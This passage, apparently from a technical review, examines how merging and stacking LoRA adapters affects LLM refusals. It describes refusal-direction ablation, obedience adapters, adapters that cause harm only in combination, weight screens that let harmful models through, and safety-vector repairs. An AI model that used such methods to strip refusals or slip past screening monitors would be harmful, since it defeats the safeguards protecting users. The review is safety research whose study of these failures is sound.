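Here m is the margin, d_i is the change that adapter i causes alone, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin with respect to the weights. A stack of k adapters has k separate effects and k(k − 1)/2 pairwise interactions, so the interactions outnumber the separate effects when k is greater than 3.

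Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of four adapters lowers a margin of 1.0 by only 0.1, and that each pair lowers it by a further 0.15. The margin is 0.65 with two adapters, 0.25 with three and −0.3 with four. Adding up only the separate effects would give 0.6 for the full stack. Interactions can also raise the margin, making the stack safer than the separate effects would indicate. Averaging weakens interactions because it scales down both adapters in a pair. With four adapters, each pairwise interaction shrinks to a sixteenth of its size.

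Gudipudi and colleagues trained one adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 30 examples of absolute obedience to the user, and another on a similarly small set of refusals. They then concatenated the two with different weights and had GPT-4 grade the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

| Weight on the refusal adapter | Weight on the obedience adapter | Answers with the worst grade (%) | Average grade |
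|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 44.2 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44.0 | 3.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 2.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 32.9 | 2.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.14 |

The first step lowered the harmful rate by 0.2 points and the last by almost 31, so extending the trend of the first three rows would not have predicted the last. This uneven drop could occur even if the adapters do not interact inside the network. If many requests have similar margins, a steady fall in the obedience adapter's influence could carry most of them across zero at about the same point. The experiment also changed both weights at once. Running the obedience adapter alone at 0.6 would show how much of the improvement came from weakening it.

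### Whether refusal can meet the condition for clean addition

There is a precise condition under which task vectors combine without interfering. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call it *weight disentanglement*. Each task t has its own set of inputs D_t, and these sets do not overlap. The condition holds if, for every choice of coefficients in some range,

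f(x; θ_ref + Σ λ_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_ref + λ_i τ_i) when x is in D_i, and f(x; θ_ref) when x is in none of the sets.

Here f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on input x. The condition means that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task. It does not require the separate components to be linear or the model to perform any task well.

To measure departures from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took pairs of tasks and counted how often the model's predictions on one task's inputs changed when they added the other task's vector. In a CLIP image model, this error was small near the reference weights and grew once the coefficients scaling the two vectors both exceeded 1. They also added the vectors of eight image-classification tasks, all scaled by one tuned coefficient. In three versions of CLIP, from smallest to largest, the merged models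 kept 76.5%, 80.0% and 88.8% of the specialists' accuracy.

The best coefficients in that work were typically below 1, whereas stacking uses exactly 1. The same work found that the property comes from pretraining. Adding vectors from networks fine-tuned from random weights gave an average accuracy of about 5%, little better than chance.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a reason the condition might hold. They prove that two task vectors do not interfere if the tasks depend on separate internal features, meaning separate columns of the weight matrices. The proof assumes that the network is approximately linear in its weights near the reference model. They add that real tasks often share features, so this separation rarely holds. Their remedy is a penalty that makes the columns of each update orthogonal to one another,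 but it is applied during fine-tuning, so it does not help a user who has downloaded finished adapters.

Disentanglement would preserve refusals if the aligned model is the reference and harmful requests lie outside every skill's set of inputs. By the second half of the condition, the stacked model would then answer those requests exactly as the aligned model does, however many adapters are loaded.

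But harmful requests can fall within the task an adapter is trained for. A request for malware is a programming request, so a programming adapter is supposed to change the answer to it. Disentanglement would then ensure only that the other adapters do no further damage. An adapter trained on general instructions has an even wider scope, because almost any request is an instruction. Ma and colleagues' Alpaca adapter, which raised Qwen's ASR from 20% to 28%, either violated disentanglement or had harmful requests within its own task, and disentanglement offers no protection in either case.

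Refusals and skills probably share features too. A refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, and every skill adapter is also trained to predict those first tokens. If maths training also adjusts the feature that favours "I cannot" over a direct answer, the proof by Liu and colleagues does not apply.

A good score on the published measure would not show that the merged model is safe either, since it covers changes only on inputs from the adapters' own tasks. Two adapters could leave each other's tasks unaffected and still change how the model answers a harmful request that belongs to neither. The measure is also an average, so an error of 1%, which is excellent for image classification, could mean a consistent failure on one kind of request in a safety test.

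Merged adapters can preserve refusal without full disentanglement, as long as the total change in the margin, interactions included, never exceeds the margin itself. Requests that the aligned model refuses by a large margin can therefore still be refused despite a good deal of interference. But the condition must hold for every harmful request, including those an attacker words specifically to have a small margin.

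### Counting the combinations

Twenty adapters form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios. The number of combinations of two or more is

2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555,

where the subtraction removes the single adapters and the empty set. If one safety test took a minute, testing the pairs would take just over three hours and testing everything would take about two years. These figures assume that every adapter is either off or at full strength. Allowing other coefficients makes the number of possible models unlimited.

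Ding points out that a platform can scan its uploads one by one in time proportional to their number, but that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. With 10,000 adapters, there are 49,995,000 pairs alone. This matters when someone other than the tester chooses the combination, as on a public hub. A company that always runs the same five adapters can just test that one stack.

This problem also matters for systems that choose adapters automatically. The method in *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects twenty adapters for each input and combines their outputs as the model runs, so there is no single merged model to test. A pool of 100 adapters would allow about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of twenty.

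Testing a random sample of combinations would find common failures but could miss rare ones. A more ambitious approach would use the second-order approximation. If interactions among three or more adapters were negligible, the refusal margins of the 20 single adapters and 190 pairs would be enough to predict those of all the larger stacks, which would take 210 tests instead of more than a million. Nobody appears to have checked whether these interactions are negligible for refusal margins.

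### What the measurements cover

Two 2026 papers, Ding's and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, report deliberately prepared components that pass safety tests individually but stop refusing harmful requests when combined. They show that passing separate tests does not guarantee a safe combination, but they don't show how often ordinary adapters would fail together by accident.

No published study appears to have tested the safety of stacking three or more adapters at full strength when all of them were trained for benign purposes. The claim that individually safe components can combine into an unsafe model is therefore well supported for deliberate attacks but almost untested for accidental failures.

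*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* extends the claim to ordinary merging, but its controls do not support this. The researchers merged unmodified pairs of whole models, each pair a chat model and another instruction-tuned model of the same family, and tested the merged models on the 520 requests in AdvBench.

| Family | Harmful answers, chat model (%) | Harmful answers, second model (%) | Harmful answers, merge (%) |
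|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

Only the Llama 3 merge was worse than both its parents. It gave 16 harmful answers and the less safe parent gave 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhe and colleagues' merges of two ordinary experts are similarly reassuring, with average ASRs of 0% to 4%. Both sets of tests covered only merges of two models and used AdvBench, whose blunt requests can miss a small loss of refusals.

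Ding's control experiment comes closer to stacking. Ding paired an ordinary coding adapter with each of two prepared adapters, one for writing style and one for maths, that cause harm only when loaded with each other. The last column of the table shows the ASR of the model with no adapter plus the adapters' separate effects.

| Adapters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR (%) | ASR if effects added (%) |
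|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | – |
| Coding | 16.0 | – |
| Style | 0.9 | – |
| Maths | 1.6 | – |
| Coding and style | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| Coding and maths | 4.3 | 12.0 |

One pair of adapters was less safe than the sum of their separate effects predicts, and the other pair was safer. The coding adapter alone did more harm than adding either of the other adapters to it, which suggests that developers should worry about single adapters first. But only one of the three adapters was made in good faith, and adapters' effects on attack success rate do not necessarily add even when their effects on the margin do.

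The evidence on larger stacks of ordinary adapters concerns skills. *LoRA on the Go* selected sets of twenty adapters, and about 16% of the pairs within a set (about 30 of 190) pointed in partly opposing directions. Benchmark performance stayed stable, so the paper concludes that destructive interference is not a dominant effect. It did not test refusals, for which a lack of opposition could be harmful. If most adapters push the model slightly towards compliance, as general instruction data seems to, updates that agree will add up instead of cancelling out.

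The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A researcher could train eight adapters on ordinary skills from one aligned model, then add them one at a time at full strength, in several random orders. After each addition, the researcher would measure the refusal margin on a mixed set of harmful requests, along with a capability score such as MMLU. Testing the average of the same adapters at each step would separate the effect of their number from the effect of their total size. If the margin fell by roughly the sum of the adapters' individual effects, careful tests of each adapter would be much more useful than the number of possible combinations suggests.

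## Where safety sits in the weights, and whether an ingredient can be screened

Running a safety test on every combination of adapters is impractical, so a check that needs only an ingredient's weights would be very useful. It would work if refusal depended on an identifiable part of the model, and if updates that didn't change this part preserved refusals. There is good evidence that refusal depends heavily on a small part of the model, but much weaker evidence that changes elsewhere preserve refusals.

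### One direction and a few per cent of the weights

While a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers, and a token's activations can contain more or less of it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that affected refusal. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased it, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

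An equivalent change to the weights had the same effect and left the models' other abilities mostly intact. The effect varied between model families. On 159 HarmBench requests, the edit raised Qwen-7B's ASR from 7.0% to 79.2%. The edited Llama-2-7B reached 79.9% without its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) but only 22.6% with it. So even in this early work, a model without its refusal direction could still refuse most requests with the help of a system prompt.

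Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for safety in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected those that mattered only for refusing, about 3% of the weights. A similar analysis of the directions in each weight matrix selected about 2.5% of them. Removing either set raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six capability tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

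The 3% is only the part of refusal that they could separate from everything else. When they removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, whether or not ordinary answers also needed them, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusal evidently uses many of the weights that the model needs for language in general.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the safety-critical weights would preserve refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on small samples of Alpaca while freezing a growing share of its weights, starting with the most safety-critical.

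| Weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples (%) | After 50 examples (%) | After 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the weights made little difference after fine-tuning on 50 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, a task vector could leave every safety-critical weight untouched and still undo refusals. The attack success rates are far higher than those Qi and colleagues measured after a full pass over Alpaca, probably because the training was harsher and this test counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

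### Several kinds of refusal with a shared core

Later work still treats refusal as concentrated but suggests that it involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, requests the model lacked the ability or information to fulfil, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to orthogonal.

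Adding almost any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma-2-9B, each made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of harmless ones. The style of refusal differed, with one direction producing moral objections and another producing confusion about the question. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which left Qwen-7B's refusal rate at its starting 50%.

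Erasing directions gave less uniform results. On a pooled set of prompts that the models had refused, erasing the direction for core safety requests undid only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal undid 69.5% to 87.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a substantial common component. They also write that erasing the core safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled figures. Either way, the direction researchers find depends on the prompts they use to look for it.

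In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) traced refusal in six aligned models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to under 5% of the parameters. These were mostly in the early and final layers and largely shared across five categories of harm. Changing only those weights raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals of crime-related requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. After a similar change to the same kind of matrix, made without selecting weights, the model refused 86.0% of crime-related requests but also 15.4% of harmless prompts. The selected weights therefore seem more specific to refusal than their neighbours. However, the search covered only one type of matrix in each layer, so it does not show that the rest of the network matters less.

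*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), however, compared the main directions of different weight updates and found no evidence of a separate region for safety. Updates from harmful and helpful fine-tuning overlapped strongly. In models that had received extra safety training, the strongest overlap was between the helpful updates and the safety updates. The paper argues that these directions form a general "learning subspace" that almost any training uses.

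This conflicts less with the other results than it appears to, because the "safety subspace" a researcher finds depends on which two models' weights they subtract. Safety training changes how a model talks and follows instructions as well as what it refuses, so the main directions of its update reflect all three. Comparing an aligned model with a version that has only the refusals removed isolates a much narrower change.

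### The safety subspace and the overlap score

Ma and colleagues subtract the refusal-removed model from the aligned model, so their safety vector is the change that would restore refusal. Let V be the part of this vector that belongs to one weight matrix. A singular value decomposition writes V as a sum of simple matrices in order of size,

V = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …,

where each u is a direction in the layer's output, each w is a direction in its input, and each σ gives the size of that piece. The *safety subspace* S of this layer consists of all combinations of u₁ to u_k, for some small k. If U is the matrix with those k vectors as its columns, and T is the part of an ingredient's task vector that belongs to the same weight matrix, the *overlap* is

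overlap = ‖UUᵀT‖² / ‖T‖².

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, often called the energy, and UUᵀT is the part of T that lies inside S. An overlap of 0 means the ingredient's update has no component in the subspace, and 1 means it lies entirely inside. Computing the overlap requires the weights of the aligned model, of a version with refusal removed, and of the ingredient, but no harmful prompts.

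Ma and colleagues profiled the safety vectors of five models and found each vector almost one-dimensional in every layer, with σ₁ 69 to 96 times as large as σ₂. To check that the subspace matters, they removed its first direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The static ASR rose from 20% to 64%, while GSM8K and MMLU scores each fell by only about one point. This shows that disturbing S can destroy refusals, but not that an update outside S will preserve them.

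A small overlap can also arise by chance. An unrelated update to a matrix with 4,096 rows has on average k/4,096 of its energy inside S, or about 0.002 for k = 8. Scores near this level mean only that the update has no particular relation to the subspace.

### Why the score has no sign

The score squares every number, so it discards the sign of the change. Suppose a layer has two output numbers and S is the first axis, with positive values favouring refusal. One ingredient's update is (0.3, 0.4) and another's is (−0.3, 0.4). Both have an overlap of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, although the first pushes towards refusal and the second pushes away from it.

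Keeping the sign would only partly help. An update of the form u·aᵀ adds (a·x)u to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input. If a is (1, −1), then a·x is +1 for the input (2, 1) and −1 for the input (1, 2). The same update can therefore push a model towards refusing one prompt and towards answering another.

A high overlap shows that an ingredient changes something refusal depends on, but the change may strengthen refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues strengthened refusal by editing a small set of weights that it uses. An ingredient trained to refuse jailbreaks, like the one in Choudhary and colleagues' Gemma merges, might also have a high overlap. Ma and colleagues did not score any such ingredient, so nobody knows how often the screen would reject one that makes a merge safer.

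### What the overlap score detected

The overlap score was almost three orders of magnitude higher for refusal-removed models than for adapters trained on ordinary skills. The refusal-removed versions of three aligned models scored 0.992 or 0.993. For Qwen, Ma and colleagues also scored adapters they had trained on mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law, and all five scored 0.0011 or 0.0012. Tiny updates don't explain these low scores, since the medical adapter's task vector was 78% as long as the safety vector.

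The 0.99 score is partly a result of how the test is constructed, as Ma and colleagues say. The refusal-removed ingredient's task vector points in the opposite direction to the safety vector that defines S, and the score ignores signs. The first eight directions of each safety vector hold about 99% of its energy, so scoring the safety vector against itself would give nearly the same result.

The skill adapters' scores are more informative because those adapters were not used to define S. But a low score is useful only if it predicts a safe merge, and Ma and colleagues tested this for just two of the five skills. On Qwen, neither the programming merge nor the maths merges showed a clear rise in ASR. For medicine, finance and law, they computed only the overlap.

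Their maths results on Mistral count against the prediction. The maths adapter had an overlap of 0.0012 on both Mistral and Qwen, yet merging it clearly weakened Mistral's refusals. Screening by overlap alone would have approved both merges.

### What it missed

Ma and colleagues also scored six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that developers had altered to comply with more requests. The table lists each version's overlap, its own static ASR, and, for those they merged into the aligned Qwen at λ = 0.6, the ASR after merging. The aligned model's ASR is 20%.

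| How the developer altered the model | Overlap | Own ASR (%) | ASR after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same refusal-removal method as the model that defines S | 0.99 | 61 | 46 |
| Another removal method, later version | 0.32 | 68 | 62 |
| A third developer's model, earlier version | 0.29 | 67 | – |
| Another removal method, earlier version | 0.003 | 21 | no increase |
| A third developer's model, later version | 0.002 | 42 | – |
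| Ordinary fine-tuning towards compliance | 0.001 | 63 | 47 |

The most serious failure is in the last row. That model answered harmful requests as readily as the one in the first row, but its overlap was the same as a maths adapter's. Merging it raised the static ASR from 20% to 47% and the ASR under the GCG attack from 48% to 62%. Its task vector was only 12% as long as the safety vector, so neither its length nor its overlap indicated the danger.

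Overlap scores in the middle of the range are no more reliable. The model with an overlap of 0.32 did more damage to the merge than the one with 0.99, because it was already more compliant. Two model versions from the same developer scored 0.003 and 0.32. Across all six models, the rank correlation between overlap and the model's own ASR is only about 0.3. No threshold separates the harmless model at 0.003 from the harmful ones at 0.001 and 0.002.

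Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment helps explain the pattern. A refusal-removal method that edits one direction leaves a recognisable trace in the weights, but ordinary training can remove refusals through many different weight changes, and S describes only one way of losing them.

The harmless instruction adapter trained on Alpaca, which mildly weakened Qwen's refusals, had an overlap of 0.034. Ma and colleagues count it as a miss because almost all of its update lies outside S. Its overlap was still about thirty times the skill adapters', so a cut-off of 0.01 would have flagged it. But that cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, and with only one adapter of this type, there is no way to tell whether it would work on another.

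Ma and colleagues also tried to predict how much a merge would raise the ASR under GCG. Their predictor used the overlap, how concentrated it was in particular layers, the task vector's length relative to the safety vector, and the share of weights on which the two vectors had opposite signs. They fitted it on two aligned models and tested it on the third, repeating this for each model. Its rankings were no better than those from randomly shuffled outcomes. With three models and two ingredients, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship, so the result is weak evidence against prediction in general, but no validated predictor exists.

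### Reading the training objective from an adapter

A second approach uses examples instead of a reference subspace. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters of known origin for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained a classifier to recognise the harmful ones from their weights. Most of the drifted adapters came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with the preferences reversed so that the model learned to prefer the worse one.

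| Adapters | How they were made | Number | Mean ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 10 | 11.2 |
| Reversed harmlessness | DPO with reversed preferences | 8 | 26.6 |
| Reversed helpfulness | DPO with reversed preferences | 6 | 15.3 |
| Computed | Built from activations, without training | 10 | incoherent output |
| Earlier prototypes | DPO | 4 | not in the main analysis |

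For each adapter, Paul computed the singular values and vectors of its update in 56 weight matrices. The classifier used the update's size, how evenly its energy was spread, and how closely its main directions matched those of the average ordinary adapter. The direction features mattered most. An update's size indicated how long the adapter had been trained but not what it had been trained for.

Paul reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted adapter gets a higher drift score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 1.00 both at separating ordinary from drifted adapters and at telling reversed harmlessness from reversed helpfulness. The test sets had only 11 adapters for the main comparison and 5 for the harder one.

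On 24 adapters, the classifier's score also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ASR on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests. The scores fell into two clusters, near 0.001 for the ordinary adapters and near 0.999 for the DPO ones. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the DPO adapters being more harmful on average, rather than an ability to predict how harmful each adapter is. The classifier also scored the reversed-helpfulness adapters as drifted, although their ASR was only about four points above that of the ordinary ones.

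A larger problem with the comparison is that every ordinary adapter came from plain fine-tuning and every trained drifted adapter from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. Benign DPO adapters would test this, but the experiment has none. The distinction between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness is more convincing, because both groups were trained with the same method and settings.

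When Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO adapters to the computed ones, the AUC was 0.00. The classifier rated every computed adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. The computed adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so part of this failure may come from a faulty method of building them. Still, like the overlap score, the classifier was built on one way of changing a model and gave reassuring scores to changes made in another way.

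Among adapters known to have reversed harmlessness, ranking by the length of the update matched ranking by ASR almost perfectly (a correlation of about 0.99). This result is exploratory and comes from eight adapters that differed mainly in how long Paul trained them. A developer who downloads an adapter would rarely know its type of drift for certain. Paul tested each adapter on its own, so the study does not show how a score would carry over to a merge with other ingredients or a smaller λ.

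### What a weight screen can certify

A high overlap is a good reason to reject an ingredient of unknown origin, or at least to test it. In the table of six public models, a threshold of 0.1 would have flagged three, all of which answered more than 60% of harmful requests. But it would have passed two others that answered 42% and 63%. A low overlap therefore shows only that the ingredient lacks the particular edit that defines the subspace.

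A developer who uses the screen should score the total update of a planned merge as well as each ingredient. Suppose twenty adapters of equal length each have an overlap of 0.001, and their small components inside S all point the same way while the rest of their updates are unrelated. When the adapters are added together, the energy inside S grows with the square of their number, while the energy outside S grows only in proportion to it. The total update then has an overlap of about 0.02, twenty times any one adapter's. Scoring the total takes one extra calculation, but it has all the other weaknesses of the score.

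Examining the ingredient alone isn't enough, because the maths merges on Qwen and Mistral suggest that the aligned model can decide the outcome. A reliable screen is possible in principle if it uses the weights of both, since together they determine how the merge behaves. But it would have to account for how close each refusal is to failing, and running the merged model on harmful requests is a much simpler way to find that out.

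Ma and colleagues report that a static test of 400 requests takes only minutes per model, and they acknowledge that testing an ingredient directly is more sensitive than their overlap score. But the score needs no prompts or judge, so it could help a model hub decide which of thousands of uploads to test first.

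## Adding safety back by weight arithmetic

Ma and colleagues used a safety vector, the weight difference between a safer and a less safe version of one model, to look for dangerous components of a merge. A developer can also add such a vector to a model that has lost its refusal behavior. If refusal can be added and subtracted like the skills in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, this repair takes one addition per weight.

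### RESTA: a safety vector added after fine-tuning

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version RESTA, short for restoring safety through task arithmetic. The formula is

θ_repaired = θ_FT + γd, where d = θ_A − θ_U.

θ_FT is the fine-tuned model, θ_A is the aligned model it came from, and θ_U is a deliberately unaligned copy of θ_A. The repair strength γ is set to 0.5 for every task.

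Bhardwaj and colleagues make θ_U by fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. This removes refusals and leaves most other abilities intact, so d mostly reflects safety. If they subtracted the pretrained model instead, d would include helpfulness as well as refusal.

They reason that fine-tuning makes a useful change u and also removes some amount β of the safety vector:

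θ_FT = θ_A + u − βd, so θ_repaired = θ_A + u − (β − γ)d.

The repair is exact when γ equals β, but a developer doesn't know β. If fine-tuning removed 0.3 of d, a γ of 0.5 adds back 0.2 too much, and the model may start refusing harmless requests. If fine-tuning removed 0.8, the same γ adds back 0.3 too little.

The equation also assumes that refusals disappeared along d, which is not always true. The public Qwen model that a developer had fine-tuned towards compliance lost its refusals through an update that barely overlapped the safety subspace. Adding a safety vector to that model would not reverse the update, but it would push the model towards refusal through a different change to the weights, which might still work.

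Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it separately on five harmless datasets: Alpaca in English, Chinese and Hindi, a programming set and a maths set. They made one safety vector for LoRA training and one for full fine-tuning, and used each for all five datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over the five models.

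| Test | LoRA, fine-tuned | LoRA, after RESTA | All weights, fine-tuned | All weights, after RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA (550 questions) | 33.6 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Three older benchmarks | 18.6 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 1.6 |

The older benchmarks are a cleaner test than CatQA, because Bhardwaj and colleagues took the 100 questions they used to create the safety vector from CatQA. The vector also lowered the rate of harmful answers on Chinese and Vietnamese versions of CatQA by 17 to 26 points. The researchers report that the repaired models kept most of their task performance, but the harm scores don't measure whether those models had begun refusing ordinary questions.

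### Going part of the way back to the aligned model

RESTA needs harmful questions and a second fine-tuning run. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use neither. They average the model before fine-tuning with the model after it:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_FT.

Because the expert was fine-tuned from the aligned model, the merge keeps all the safety training and shrinks only the skill update. For a LoRA adapter, which is what Farn and colleagues trained, this is the same as loading the adapter at a lower scale.

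They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four skills, with three random seeds for each, and chose λ using only skill performance on held-out data. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are percentages on the 330 harmful requests written by Qi and colleagues, and the WildGuard classifier judged the responses. The aligned model's ASR was 1.2%.

| Skill | Skill score, aligned | Skill score, fine-tuned | Skill score, merged | ASR, fine-tuned | ASR, merged |
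|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Medical assistance | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

No skill got worse, and the medical model stopped giving nearly all of its harmful answers. The shrunken update was apparently still large enough to preserve the skill but too small to break most refusals. However, the medical and tool-use scores measure only how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so they may miss a modest loss of quality.

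The pattern held on two other models, with smaller effects. Medical fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR from 5.9% to 9.8%, and the merge lowered it to 1.9%, below the aligned model's rate. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuning raised the ASR from 3.0% to 7.0%, and the merge lowered it to 4.6%.

On the medical task, SLERP merges had an ASR of 24.3%, against 4.1% for the linear average. This gap is hard to explain because the two methods should give nearly the same weights when the models are this close, as they did in Choudhary and colleagues' Gemma merges. Different coefficients can't be the whole reason, since Farn and colleagues found that the ASR also rose faster with λ under SLERP. The gap may come from a difference in how the two merges were implemented.

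The bigger doubt is whether the method works when refusals weaken well before λ reaches full strength. Farn and colleagues found the best balance at a λ of 0.5 to 0.6. In Ma and colleagues' grid, the maths skill weakened Mistral's refusals as much at λ = 0.6 as at full strength, so averaging would not have recovered Mistral's refusals at that weight. Farn and colleagues tested models from the Llama-3 and Gemma families, all of which refused nearly every request to begin with.

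### MergeAlign: an alignment vector plus a domain vector

A developer can average an expert with its own aligned parent only if it has one. Many experts come from a pretrained model and never had safety training. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose MergeAlign for this case:

θ_merged = θ_P + τ_d + τ_a, where τ_d = θ_expert − θ_P and τ_a = θ_A − θ_P.

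The method needs three sets of weights (pretrained, expert and aligned) but no data, and it runs on a CPU. In the notation used earlier for merges with less aligned models, τ_a is s and τ_d is t, so the result is θ_P + s + t, which keeps all of the alignment training and the expert's training. The reference must be the pretrained model, because a task vector measured from the aligned model would subtract s.

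The main test used two experts, one made by further pretraining Llama-3-8B on medicine and the other on finance. The aligned model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Thakkar and colleagues compared MergeAlign with applying ORPO, a form of preference training, directly to the expert. The table below gives the results for medicine in percent. The safety column is the share of safe answers to 3,021 BeaverTails prompts.

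| Method | Medical benchmarks | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO with LoRA | 59.8 | 81.5 |
| ORPO with LoRA, better safety data | 60.3 | 86.1 |
| ORPO on all weights | 58.6 | 89.6 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 |

MergeAlign matched the aligned model's safety in both fields with little loss of domain skill. The comparison with ORPO is a little unfair because the alignment vector comes from Meta's own large-scale training, while the ORPO runs used public data and modest computing power. For a developer with access to both, Meta's more extensive training is a reason to use the vector.

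SLERP between the expert and the aligned model did about as well as MergeAlign on the domain benchmarks but scored roughly ten points lower on safety. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that changing all the parameters causes interference. A simpler explanation is dilution, since interpolating halfway keeps only about half of the alignment vector s, while MergeAlign keeps all of it.

On Qwen-2.5 models, MergeAlign made a programming expert safer with little loss of skill, but it made the maths expert both less safe and less skilled. Randomly dropping half of each task vector with DARE helped somewhat but did not fix the problem. Thakkar and colleagues think mathematical reasoning may be unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

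Vector length is another possible explanation. They found that their merged Llama models were about equally far from the expert and from the aligned model. The merge is θ_P + s + t, so its distance from the aligned model is the length of t and its distance from the expert is the length of s. The two vectors must therefore have been about equally long. Measuring both lengths, which would take minutes, would show whether the maths expert's vector is much longer than the alignment vector. If it is, it could overwhelm the alignment vector, much as the refuser overwhelmed the harm grader in Choudhary and colleagues' merges.

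The main experiments include no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The good medical score at least shows that the model does not refuse medical questions indiscriminately. Thakkar and colleagues point out that Llama-3-8B-Instruct is almost perfectly safe on their tests, and that a less well aligned model might pass on less safety.

### Safety training merged, against safety data mixed

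RESTA and MergeAlign add safety to a model that lacks it. A developer training from scratch can either train separate models on safety data and general data and then merge them, or train a single model on both. Two papers with the same main title compare these approaches.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merged models with a single model trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data. They worked in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and started every run from the same checkpoint of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model whose developers had not optimised it for safety. For each merge, they trained one model only on safety data and another only on general instructions, then searched over five coefficient values for combining them. They ran the experiment with ordinary fine-tuning and again with DPO.

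The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers relative to the starting checkpoint, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers over the checkpoint's on ordinary prompts. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Harm reduced, fine-tuning (%) | Answers preferred, fine-tuning (%) | Harm reduced, DPO (%) | Answers preferred, DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
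| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Mixture, 15% safety data | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
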